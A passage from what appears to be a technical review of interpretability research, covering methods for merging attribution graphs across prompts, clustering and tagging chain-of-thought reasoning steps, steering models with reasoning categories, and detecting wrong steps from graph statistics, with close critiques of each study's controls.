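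The researchers compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups of neurons from the Dallas question. The expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, and the language model's averaged 0.77 and 0.81. Researchers had formed all eight groups by hand in an earlier study, so the comparison doesn't show that the automatic groups are as good as human ones. The language model also had an advantage, because its result was the best of 20 attempts, chosen using the same score as the comparison.

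The short labels can also mislead. The paper labels one cluster "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another. Someone who read only the second label would probably mistake a cluster about one state for a general step in the reasoning.

### What happened when researchers switched groups off

Setting a cluster to zero tests whether the model depends on it. On the Dallas question, Llama gave Austin a probability of 96.5%. With the "capital city first token" cluster set to zero, its top answer became Texas, at 93.4%, as we would expect if the cluster turns a state into its capital. With "Dallas Texas" set to zero, Austin fell to 52.7% and Oklahoma rose to 22.1%. Setting most clusters to zero had little effect.

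One cluster, labeled "state name bias", seems to contribute to a mistake. On a question whose answer was Atlanta, the model apparently favored the state, Georgia. Switching off clusters that had almost no effect left Georgia with a probability of about 63% and Atlanta with about 34%. Switching off "state name bias" put Atlanta ahead, 43.6% to 34.0%. But on a question about California, switching off the same cluster lowered the probability of the correct answer, Sacramento, from about 94% to 74%, so "bias" describes only part of what the cluster does.

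The largest experiment covered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with 256 clusters. Plots of each cluster's influence against the two numbers showed clear patterns. One cluster was influential when the sum was even. Another, "sums near 42", was influential when the sum was around 40 or 140. This agrees with earlier findings that models add using a collection of rough rules, each of which narrows down the answer.

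In the worked example, 18 + 24, the researchers tested each relevant cluster by setting it to zero and, separately, by doubling it. The top answer was 42 every time. The most damaging change left the probability of 42 at 70.3%, compared with about 92% for changes to clusters that had no visible effect. Setting the "sums near 42" cluster to zero left the probability at 93.8%, so the model could produce the answer without the cluster whose label matches it best.

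As with circuits, redundancy could explain this, since dozens of rough rules may each make 42 more likely. The clusters may then be real parts of the computation even though none is necessary, and the researchers would have to switch off several at once to find out. The labels may also describe when a cluster is active better than what it does. One worked sum isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

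The researchers also applied the method to a case in which the model gave harmful medical advice, and found clusters that strongly affected how often it gave such advice.

### Grouping features by role

Birardi and Paulo compare features across prompts by testing each feature on new prompts. For each attribution graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved. They record where each feature is most active in each probe, then use fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

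One feature in the Dallas graph was active on the word "is", which wasn't enough to identify its role. In the probes, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", generally just before the word "capital", so it was named "Say (capital)". "Say" means that the feature promotes an upcoming word. Other features respond to a single word, to a family of related words, or diffusely to a whole phrase. Features with the same role and name form a group. In the Dallas graph, this grouping placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

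To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model give the wrong capital. They took a question about one state, suppressed the features for that state, and boosted the features for another. With Texas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points, they could compare their groups with ones that a person had made for the Dallas graph:

| Features boosted | Starting states redirected to Austin | Average number of features boosted |
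|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4 |
| 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The last row is the most useful control. This control used the same features as the human groups and the same search for the best combination and strength, but it never succeeded. So the match between a group's name and its features matters, and boosting many influential features doesn't explain the result by itself. But the human groups did nearly as well as the automatic groups with a small fraction of the features, so most of the automatic groups' features may be unnecessary.

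Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. Success rates on three other tasks ranged from 18.9% for the first names of painters to 77.8% for the authors of books.

These swaps match features that need not appear in the same graph. Texas replaces California because both fill the middle position in a chain from city to state to capital. Grouping features by position comes closer to capturing a reasoning pattern than a cluster for Texas does. However, Birardi and Paulo specified the three positions in advance, so the method confirmed a pattern they already knew. It would be harder to use on a task whose steps are unknown.

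### Annotating a thousand graphs

A simpler approach is to have a language model group the features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The model then grouped the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigned the rest to groups in batches, and cleaned up the groups.

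They tried this on 100 questions about capitals, half involving US states and half involving countries. In 97 of the graphs, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Two of the other three contained suitable features that the pipeline missed, and the third had none left after pruning.

This result is weaker than it looks because GPT-5 mini was also given the question and Gemma's top three answers. A model can easily infer the missing step, Texas, from a question about Dallas and the answer "Austin". Its instructions were to take names from the feature descriptions, but a better check would be to give it the features from an unrelated graph and count how often it still answers Texas. Patel and colleagues have causal evidence that the groups are real. Suppressing the intermediate group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made that answer more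 likely. This was also true for questions Gemma had got wrong, so some of those failures may involve a weak intermediate step.

Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 93.4% of the time for the automatic groups, 66.6% for the human groups and 22.1% for random groups. The high score for the automatic groups isn't surprising, because the pipeline had grouped features by their descriptions. A person might group two features because they play the same part in the graph, even if their descriptions look different, and such a group would score lower on this test. When the task was to recognise texts that activate the group's features, the automatic and human groups scored almost the same, at 83.2% and 81.8%.

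In a separate run, they annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-5.4 rated each graph for signs of interesting computation, such as hidden intermediate concepts. The researchers read the ten best candidates and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text never mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

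This run searched many graphs but didn't merge them. Finding a recurring pattern would mean counting how many of the 1,000 graphs contain similar groups with similar connections, which would require consistent names. The run also couldn't have found clusters of failures, because Patel and colleagues kept only sentences where Gemma's top prediction was the correct next word.

The approach worked less well for arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the structure identified in earlier research. The texts that activate a feature may all contain numbers, but a reader may not be able to tell from them that the feature responds to even sums. Attribution profiles over 10,000 sums made that pattern easy to see.

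### Breadth and peak

How we average across prompts determines whether a feature that is important for one prompt and irrelevant to nine others counts as part of the shared explanation. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) makes this choice explicit. The method changes one fact in a model, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looks for features whose role in the attribution graph changes.

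To combine several phrasings of the same fact, the method adds up each feature's scores over all token positions, so it no longer matters where in the sentence the feature appears. It divides the total by the median for that phrasing and discards features whose activation rose in some phrasings and fell in others. It then takes a power mean of the remaining scores:

combined score = ((s₁^ρ + … + s_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

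Here *m* is the number of phrasings. Friedman and Song call the result "breadth" when ρ is ½ and "peak" when ρ is 2. Consider two features with the same ordinary mean over four phrasings:

| Scores | Ordinary mean | Breadth | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The first feature scores higher on breadth and the second on peak. Breadth seems the better choice for finding reasoning patterns, because a pattern has to recur. Peak could be more useful for finding rare failures, but it would also pick up noise from a single oddly phrased prompt. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so we don't know how well either version works.

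Judging features only by how widely they recur can also mislead, because the researchers' own intervention can make a feature recur. Among 25 edits, one feature changed in four, all involving French facts, which makes sense because it promotes French words. Another feature was prominent in twelve unrelated edits and had no clear interpretation. It appeared at the position and in the layers where the editing technique changes the model, so it probably reflects the editing rather than any of the facts.

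The same problem affects the raw number of changes. Over 500 edits, a simple comparison counted 94.4% of the nodes in the edited models' graphs as new. Friedman and Song then measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit shouldn't affect. They kept only nodes whose change was larger than 99% of those changes, which left 14.0%.

### A shared core

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build attribution graphs that explain a concept inside the model, whereas most attribution graphs explain an output token. They train a probe to detect the concept from the model's activations and trace which features raise the probe's score. They do this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

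The choice of target changes an attribution graph considerably. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the concept graph reduced the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the token graph changed the next token every time but barely affected the probe score. Merging graphs therefore makes sense only if they explain the same kind of target.

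Palit and colleagues then compared the concept graphs for 100 prompts per concept. Many features differed between graphs, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They conclude that different circuits share a common core.

A random feature is an easy baseline to beat, though. Most of a transcoder's many features are inactive on any given prompt, so almost any feature that responds to common words would appear more often than average. The features in the core also give reason for caution. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active for positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the subject matter, and many of the prompts were film reviews. For reasoning, one feature appeared in 71 graphs and in none of the graphs for simple recall,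 but it responds to phrases like "formal or casual", which are common in questions that compare two things. Both features may reflect the dataset more than how the model judges sentiment or reasons. Comparing film reviews with positive and negative texts on other subjects would help to separate subject matter from sentiment.

### What the features miss

These methods can only merge what the graphs contain. An error node, which holds whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, has no texts that activate it and no stable meaning, so there is no good way to match it with an error node in another graph. If an important step runs through error nodes in every prompt, adding more prompts won't reveal it, because averaging reduces noise but can't recover a step that is consistently missing.

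The missing part can be large. In the Dallas graph, the eight groups that Birardi and Paulo found carried only 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, and the human-made groups carried 30%.

The omissions can also differ between groups of prompts, which is a bigger problem for comparisons. Friedman and Song edited a fact in a model but kept the same transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the share of influence passing through features instead of error nodes fell by a median of about 0.3, but it hardly changed on prompts about other facts. The transcoder was therefore least reliable where the model had changed. Similarly, if a model fails by doing something unusual that the transcoder never learned to represent, the merged graph for the failures might look like the graph for the successes with a few features missing.

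Using neurons avoids this kind of error, because neurons are part of the model itself. But *ADAG* still discards neurons below its threshold, and its gradients don't pass through the part of attention that determines which earlier words the model attends to. Transcoder graphs also leave this part out, so if two prompts differ mainly in which earlier word the model attends to, neither approach would explain the difference.

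### The cost of merging

Building the graphs now takes fairly little compute. Tracing all 10,000 sums for *ADAG* took about six hours on four high-end GPUs, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per sum. Longer prompts and larger models would take more. Comparing the features also takes a lot of compute, since 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and each pair may need to be compared in many prompts.

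Annotating a graph with GPT-5 mini costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has 585, so 1,000 graphs would cost between $50 and $600. A person taking one to two hours per graph would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on a single, slower GPU, so 10,000 graphs would take at least 2,300 GPU-hours.

These figures exclude most of the testing. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions to check groups for four kinds of question. Friedman and Song needed 10.3 GPU-hours to test features from 24 edits, even though they changed only one fact at a time. Testing combinations of groups, as the addition example seems to require, would take far more compute because the 256 clusters form 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million sets of three.

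## Finding recurring steps in written reasoning

Written reasoning is much easier to collect than attribution graphs, and it divides naturally into steps. Some steps, such as restating the question or checking a result, appear in very different problems. Researchers can therefore pool chains of thought from thousands of problems and look for steps that recur. Some researchers group the steps by their text, and others by the activations the model produced while writing them.

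### Clustering sentences by meaning

In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo solve 1,000 school maths problems step by step. An embedding model turned each sentence of the solutions into a vector, giving similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The vectors were then clustered with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Another language model read a sample of sentences from each cluster and gave the cluster a name.

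Each cluster has a correctness rate, which is the share of its sentences that came from solutions with the right final answer. The model solved 84.9% of the problems, but the rates varied widely:

| Cluster | Sentences | Correctness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating total cost of items | 26 | 100% |
| Calculating total costs or profits | 61 | 95.1% |
| Calculating current ages and differences | 13 | 46.2% |
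| Substituting and simplifying equations | 11 | 27.3% |
| Calculating combinations with restrictions | 11 | 0% |

Parupudi concludes that the model has mastered some kinds of reasoning and fails completely at closely related ones. The correctness rate is poor evidence for this, because every sentence in a failed solution counts as failed. Suppose 20 problems ask how many different pizzas a restaurant can make. The model lists the toppings correctly every time but miscounts the combinations in 15 of them. "Listing toppings" and "counting combinations" then both have a correctness rate of 25%, although only the counting goes wrong.

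*Shape of Thought* (2025) describes chains of thought with wrong final answers as mixtures of correct and incorrect steps, and argues that other models can learn from the correct steps. A right answer can also follow bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined models trained on school maths problems with checkable reasoning. As the problems required deeper reasoning, the share of correct answers with an invalid chain of thought rose from 0.5% to 31.6%.

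Parupudi justifies this measure by arguing that a single error invalidates the whole solution. That is a reasonable way to grade a solution, but it doesn't identify the step that failed. A language model had already located the first error in each of the 151 failed solutions, so a better measure would be how often the first error falls in each cluster. This would distinguish errors in listing toppings from errors in counting combinations.

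The clusters are also small. All 11 sentences about combinations could come from one or two problems, and Parupudi doesn't report how many problems contributed to each cluster. If they came from a single problem, the rate of 0% would reflect one failure by a model that fails 15% of the time. The significance test treats the sentences as independent, which would make the probability of 11 failures out of 11 less than one in a billion. With more than 170 clusters, a few would probably also pass a 5% significance threshold by chance.

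Finally, sentence embeddings reflect subject matter. Costs and ages are problem topics as well as kinds of reasoning, so a low rate for ages might only mean that problems about ages are hard.

### Tagging steps by what they do

Tagging labels each step by its function, so checking a price and checking an age get the same tag. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) split chains of thought at paragraph breaks and asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest labels for 6,897 steps. They merged the suggestions by hand into 13 types, including problem restatement, definition recall, exploration and verification.

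They checked the tags with kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. When GPT-4o-mini tagged the same 1,000 steps five times, the kappa between its runs was 0.78. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o, and 0.46 and 0.39 with two open-weight models. No people tagged the steps, so we know that GPT-4o-mini is fairly consistent but not whether its tags are right.

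Belkhiter and colleagues then compared right and wrong answers to 1,000 competition maths problems. They counted loops, in which a model goes from checking or concluding back to restating the problem or recalling definitions, and then to checking or concluding again. They also recorded the longest run of steps with the same tag:

| Model | Loops, right answers | Loops, wrong answers | Longest run, right answers | Longest run, wrong answers |
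|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.7 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.4 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 |

Wrong answers also came with a more varied mix of step types. But the comparison doesn't account for problem difficulty. For the 8B model, 59% of the wrong answers were to problems at the hardest of five levels, compared with 26% of the right answers. Harder problems tend to need more steps, and a longer chain of thought has more room for loops, long runs and rare step types. Comparing loops per 100 steps within each difficulty level would better test whether looping is a sign of failure.

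Their other main result is more convincing because it compares earlier and later steps within the same chain of thought. They interrupted the model after every step and asked for its best answer so far. In chains of thought that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared about a third of the way through, on average. Before that point the models mostly restated the problem and recalled definitions, and after it they did much more checking and concluding. The change was abrupt and came just after the first right answer, so it probably doesn't just reflect the fact that solutions often begin with a restatement and end with a conclusion. By stopping when the mix of steps changed, Belkhiter and colleagues used 20–50% fewer tokens on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy.

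### Which step follows which

Counts of step types ignore the order of the steps. Suppose a model is looking for values that satisfy a list of conditions, and A stands for assigning a value and V for verifying a condition. The sequences AVAVAVAVA and AAVVAAVVA both contain five As and four Vs. Transition entropy distinguishes them by measuring how uncertain the type of the next step is, given the type of the current one. It is 0 bits for AVAVAVAVA, where the types always alternate, and 1 bit for AAVVAAVVA, where each type is followed by A half the time and by V half the time.

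The order of reasoning steps gives some information about whether the final answer is correct. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used step types and the transitions between them to predict which of 500 chains of thought reached the right answer. Checking right after giving an answer was associated with correct answers, while rereading the problem in the middle of a calculation was associated with wrong ones.

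In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. The task was Boolean satisfiability, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or B)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever B is true, but "A and not A" is unsatisfiable. A program can check the answers. They used text-matching rules to label each sentence of the reasoning as planning, assignment, verification, backtracking, finalisation or other.

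Their main comparison covers 105 satisfiable cases that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right. Llama's chains of thought were shorter, returned to recent patterns of steps more often (the cycle rate) and had less varied transitions. Sourav and Balwani suggest that failing models settle into repetitive checking too early. Each cell below gives the figure for wrong answers followed by the figure for right ones:

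| Wrong answers from | Right answers from | Sentences | Share of verification | Cycle rate | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 40, 60 | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B | 27, 60 | 0.74, 0.49 | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.85 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | 42, 32 | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.60 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B | 41, 41 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.59, 0.61 |
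| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-13B | 27, 31 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.34 |

The difference in length depends on the model family, since Llama3-8B's wrong answers were longer than Llama3-70B's right ones. Sourav and Balwani consider cycling and low variety more robust signs of failure because both also appear in the comparison between the two Llama models. But those differences are tiny, and they mostly disappear or reverse when the right and wrong answers come from the same model. Llama3-8B's transition entropy was 0.61 when it was right and 0.59 when it was wrong, both far below Qwen's 0.85. So the main comparison probably reflects how Llama and Qwen write more than how reasoning fails.

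Only backtracking was consistently more common in wrong answers from the same model. For Llama3-8B, it made up 3.9% of sentences in wrong answers and 2.1% in right ones. The role of verification is less clear. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared 28 elements of reasoning and found that verification made up a smaller share of models' reasoning when it was incorrect than when it was correct. This agrees with the comparisons within a single model, but not with the ones against Qwen.

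The pattern was clearer for unsatisfiable formulas. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, a model has to rule out every assignment, for example by splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. Llama3-70B often only tested candidate assignments and then wrongly declared the formula satisfiable. When Sourav and Balwani asked it to try again on 52 of these failures, it corrected 6. When they asked it to split into cases and look for contradictions, it corrected 44, and the share of sentences in which it searched for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%.

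This seems like strong evidence that the wrong procedure caused the errors, but the prompt also contained a hint. All 52 formulas were unsatisfiable, and the prompt included a note that the previous answer had been "satisfiable" and that the formula might be unsatisfiable. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show whether the model had found a better procedure or had only become more likely to answer "unsatisfiable".

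### Turning a chain of thought into a tree

Transitions show what comes next but not what a step relies on. In a puzzle about who lives where, "Bob lives in house 5" could be a new result, a repetition or a mistake, depending on what the model has already established. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, track these dependencies by building a tree:

1. A language model labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, verifying a result or rejecting a branch. It also puts the content into a standard form, so different wordings of the same result match.
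2. A program attaches the step to the earlier result it depends on. An assumption opens a new branch, and a rejection closes one.
3. Fixed rules compare the step with the tree so far. Because the tasks have checkable solutions, the program can determine whether a result follows from earlier ones and whether a branch can still lead to a correct answer.

In one house puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases and then switched between them:

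| Step | What the model did | How it relates to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Split the problem into two cases | Opens two branches |
| 86 | Left Case 2 | Premature, because Case 2 could still succeed |
| 87–88 | Derived a result | Repeats step 68 in different words |
| 90 | Derived a result | Contradicts the assumption of Case 1 |
| 112 | Rejected Case 1 | Closes the branch |
| 113 | Switched away from Case 1 | Justified by step 112 |

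Steps 86 and 113 both contain words like "alternatively" that signal a change of approach, so counting such words would treat the two steps as the same behaviour. When these words were used to flag premature switches across the dataset, about half of the flagged steps actually left a branch that could no longer succeed.

Four annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% of those flagged by a model trained to score individual steps. ARBOR's advantage was small for premature switches and repetition. The annotators confirmed 32% of the premature switches it flagged, compared with 27% of those found by searching for switching words, and 64% of the repetitions it flagged, compared with 62% of those found by text similarity.

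Some failures are more strongly associated with wrong answers than others. Li and colleagues compared chains of thought of the same length on the same task and found that the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when the model had derived something that didn't follow. Leaving a viable branch hardly changed the odds (1.07 times), but the model typically spent about a fifth of its tokens elsewhere before returning. Needlessly verifying a result again was associated with much lower odds of a wrong answer (0.37 times). The highest ratio, 10.1, was for committing to an answer that the puzzle or earlier results contradict, but it is weak evidence about what causes errors because the rule for detecting this failure checks whether the answer is correct.

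Li and colleagues also tested how much the tree adds to a sequence of labels. On a game of combining numbers to make 24, they trained classifiers to distinguish steps where a failure occurred from similar steps where it could have occurred but didn't. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random failure than to a random non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For leaving a viable branch, AUROC was 0.81 with the labels and positions of recent steps and 0.91 with the full tree. For continuing to search after finding a correct answer, it was 0.87 with either. So the order of recent steps is enough to predict some failures, but others depend on the contents of the branch. The results were generally weaker on the other two tasks.

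The method works only on tasks where a program can represent every intermediate state and check what is still possible. These include puzzles and simple planning, but not most open-ended questions. Li and colleagues also tuned the labelling to Qwen3 models, so using it on another model family would require new checks.

### Clustering activations with a small autoencoder

Sentence embeddings come from a separate model and reflect how similarly that model represents the sentences. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead clustered activations from the reasoning models themselves. They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on exam questions and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens.

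They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 50 units, whereas these networks usually have thousands or more. It rebuilds each sentence's activations as

rebuilt activations = bias + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where each d is a unit's direction, each z is how strongly the unit responds, and at most three of the z values can be non-zero. With so few units, the autoencoder can't represent individual words or topics in detail and has to use directions that many sentences share. If a sentence has values of 2.0 for unit 4 and 0.3 for unit 9, it belongs mainly to unit 4's category. This makes the autoencoder a clustering method, but unlike *k*-means, it allows a sentence to be a mixture of categories.

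Venhoff and colleagues tried ten sizes at six layers of each model. A language model named each category after reading 200 of its sentences, and a second one graded the results on three criteria:

- **Consistency** is how well the grader can use a category's description to tell which sentences belong to it.
- **Completeness** is how well sentences fit the categories they were assigned to.
- **Independence** is the share of category pairs that the grader considers clearly different.

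The average of these scores generally rose with the number of categories, but the gains slowed at around 10 to 20. Venhoff and colleagues chose between 5 and 15 categories for each model. Choosing the point where improvement slows is common, but it involves judgement and doesn't show that the model has that many distinct ways of reasoning.

The categories include numeric calculation, problem restatement and answer declaration, but they still partly reflect subject matter. One of the ten categories for the smallest model is "Legal Findings and Conclusions", presumably because the exams included law questions. A person also named 15 categories for another model without seeing the automatic names. Eight names matched and six matched partly, which Venhoff and colleagues consider strong validation. Where the names differed, the person tended to describe the topic, such as calculating physical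 properties, while the language model described a way of reasoning, such as applying known formulas. The language model was instructed to name a "cognitive function", so it might have named one even for a group of sentences about physics.

Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar categories, with 93.3% of units in one run matching a unit in another, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders. Two units counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. However, according to the paper, directions within the same autoencoder often had similarities close to 1. If that was true here, many unrelated units would have matched too, so the result needs a comparison with deliberately mismatched pairs.

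### Steering models with the categories

The best evidence for these categories comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether base models, which have no special training in reasoning, can already carry out the steps that reasoning models use. For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model produce the same next token as the reasoning model in places where the two disagreed.

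They then let the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the corresponding vector steered the base model. The measure of success was the share of the accuracy gap that this closed:

gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

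On school maths problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with steering, which recovered about 94% of the gap to the corresponding reasoning model's 97.2%. Across three maths benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and about 11% for five other models that had learned partly or entirely from examples of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while learning from examples adds or changes the steps. They acknowledge that the 11% could also be due to their method failing to find good vectors for those models.

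The controls support the categories to some extent. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse than it was without steering. So the vectors aren't interchangeable, but this doesn't show that the categories were the right way to divide the steps, because each vector was trained for its own category. A better test would be to divide the same tokens into random groups of the same sizes, train a vector for each group and measure how much of the gap those vectors recover. They might recover a lot if the base model mostly needs a general push towards writing out its reasoning, especially since its prompt didn't ask for any.

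Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, used a larger autoencoder with 2,048 units, too many for a short list of categories. They therefore had GPT-5 label steps as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and looked for units that responded to each. The autoencoder was trained without labels, but because the researchers chose the behaviours in advance, the method is better for studying a known behaviour than for discovering all the steps a model uses.

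Zhang and colleagues combined the reflection units into one direction and varied its strength in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On a set of competition problems, the model averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering, 58.6 at the strongest negative setting and 166.9 at the strongest positive one. Intermediate settings gave averages between these extremes. The direction came from maths problems but also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions, which suggests that it isn't specific to maths.

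### Whether the written steps produce the answer

All these methods could find patterns in text that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning often omits hints and biases that influenced the model. When a correct answer follows an invalid chain of thought, the written steps can't fully explain why the answer is correct.

Whether the written reasoning is faithful matters less for predicting failures. Sourav and Balwani don't assume it is, because a pattern that reliably precedes wrong answers is useful whatever causes it. Their warning score flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers to satisfiable formulas before the model finished, but they don't report how many right answers it would also have flagged. Explaining the failures is harder, because a shared pattern in the text may only be a symptom of the cause.

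Using activations partly answers the objection, because the clusters then describe the model's internal state as well as its wording. But that state might only help the model write the sentence and have no effect on the answer. Interventions provide better evidence. Steering with vectors for Venhoff and colleagues' categories greatly improved some base models' accuracy, so the vectors do affect answers in those models. The reasoning models might rely on the same categories to a different extent.

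Zhang and colleagues found a direction that made a reasoning model's predictions more confident and used it to reduce the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The test is too small to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy, but most of the reflection was apparently unnecessary. This fits with Belkhiter and colleagues' finding that models often reach the right answer early and then keep checking it.

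A type of step can therefore recur in thousands of chains of thought, and correspond to a real direction in the model's activations, without affecting many answers. To find out whether it causes failures, researchers would have to change only that step and let the model continue. In the pizza example, correcting the number of combinations should fix most of the wrong answers, while rewriting the list of toppings should fix almost none.

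## Signs of error in the model's internal computation

Wrong reasoning steps that look different in the text might still have something in common inside the model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for such similarities in attribution graphs. Methods for merging these graphs have to match features across prompts, but Zhao and colleagues mostly ignored what the features mean and compared general properties of the graphs, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

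### Circuit-based reasoning verification

The method replaces the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at any token. For every step in a chain of thought, the researchers build an attribution graph at the step's last token and keep the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers. Some describe its size and the model's uncertainty, such as the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token. Others describe how strongly the features are active and in which layers. The rest describe the graph's topology, such as the density of connections and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. They train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is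 wrong.

The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths word problems. For the expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was right. For the word problems, they relied only on the larger model's labels. They discarded all steps after the first error, because a later step can be a valid calculation that uses a wrong number.

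| Problems | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC with graphs | AUROC of best baseline | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| School maths | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 school maths steps, 66 are wrong. The classifier would catch 63 of these but also flag 744 of the 934 correct steps, so only 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% if steps were picked at random. On arithmetic, the false-positive rate is much lower, but errors are so rare that only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. Building a graph for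 every step also takes a lot of computation, and Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific tool rather than a practical checker.

The graph classifier's lead over the baselines is hard to interpret. For arithmetic and school maths, the best baseline was a score computed from the model's output. Unlike the graph classifier, this score doesn't learn from labelled steps. Probes trained on the model's activations did learn from labels, but their AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.56. For two of the three datasets, they worked best on the token embeddings, which exist before the model has computed anything. The probes may have been a poor fit for data with so few errors, in which case better ones could close some of the gap.

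Zhao and colleagues call the list of numbers a "structural fingerprint", but the topological numbers mattered least on arithmetic. Removing them lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the numbers about activation and influence lowered it to 0.883.

Difficulty could also explain the result, since longer expressions cause more errors and probably produce different graphs. But the method kept its lead among arithmetic expressions with the same number of operators, so length can't be the whole explanation for arithmetic. On school maths, a graph built just before the model wrote a step predicted errors as well as one built just after it (AUROC 0.703 and 0.702). On arithmetic, building the graph after the step instead of before it raised AUROC from 0.860 to 0.925. The arithmetic graphs therefore seem to contain information about the calculation itself, whereas the school maths graphs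 may mostly reflect how hard the next step is.

### Signs that are specific to a domain

Zhao and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other two kinds of problem, and trained one on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
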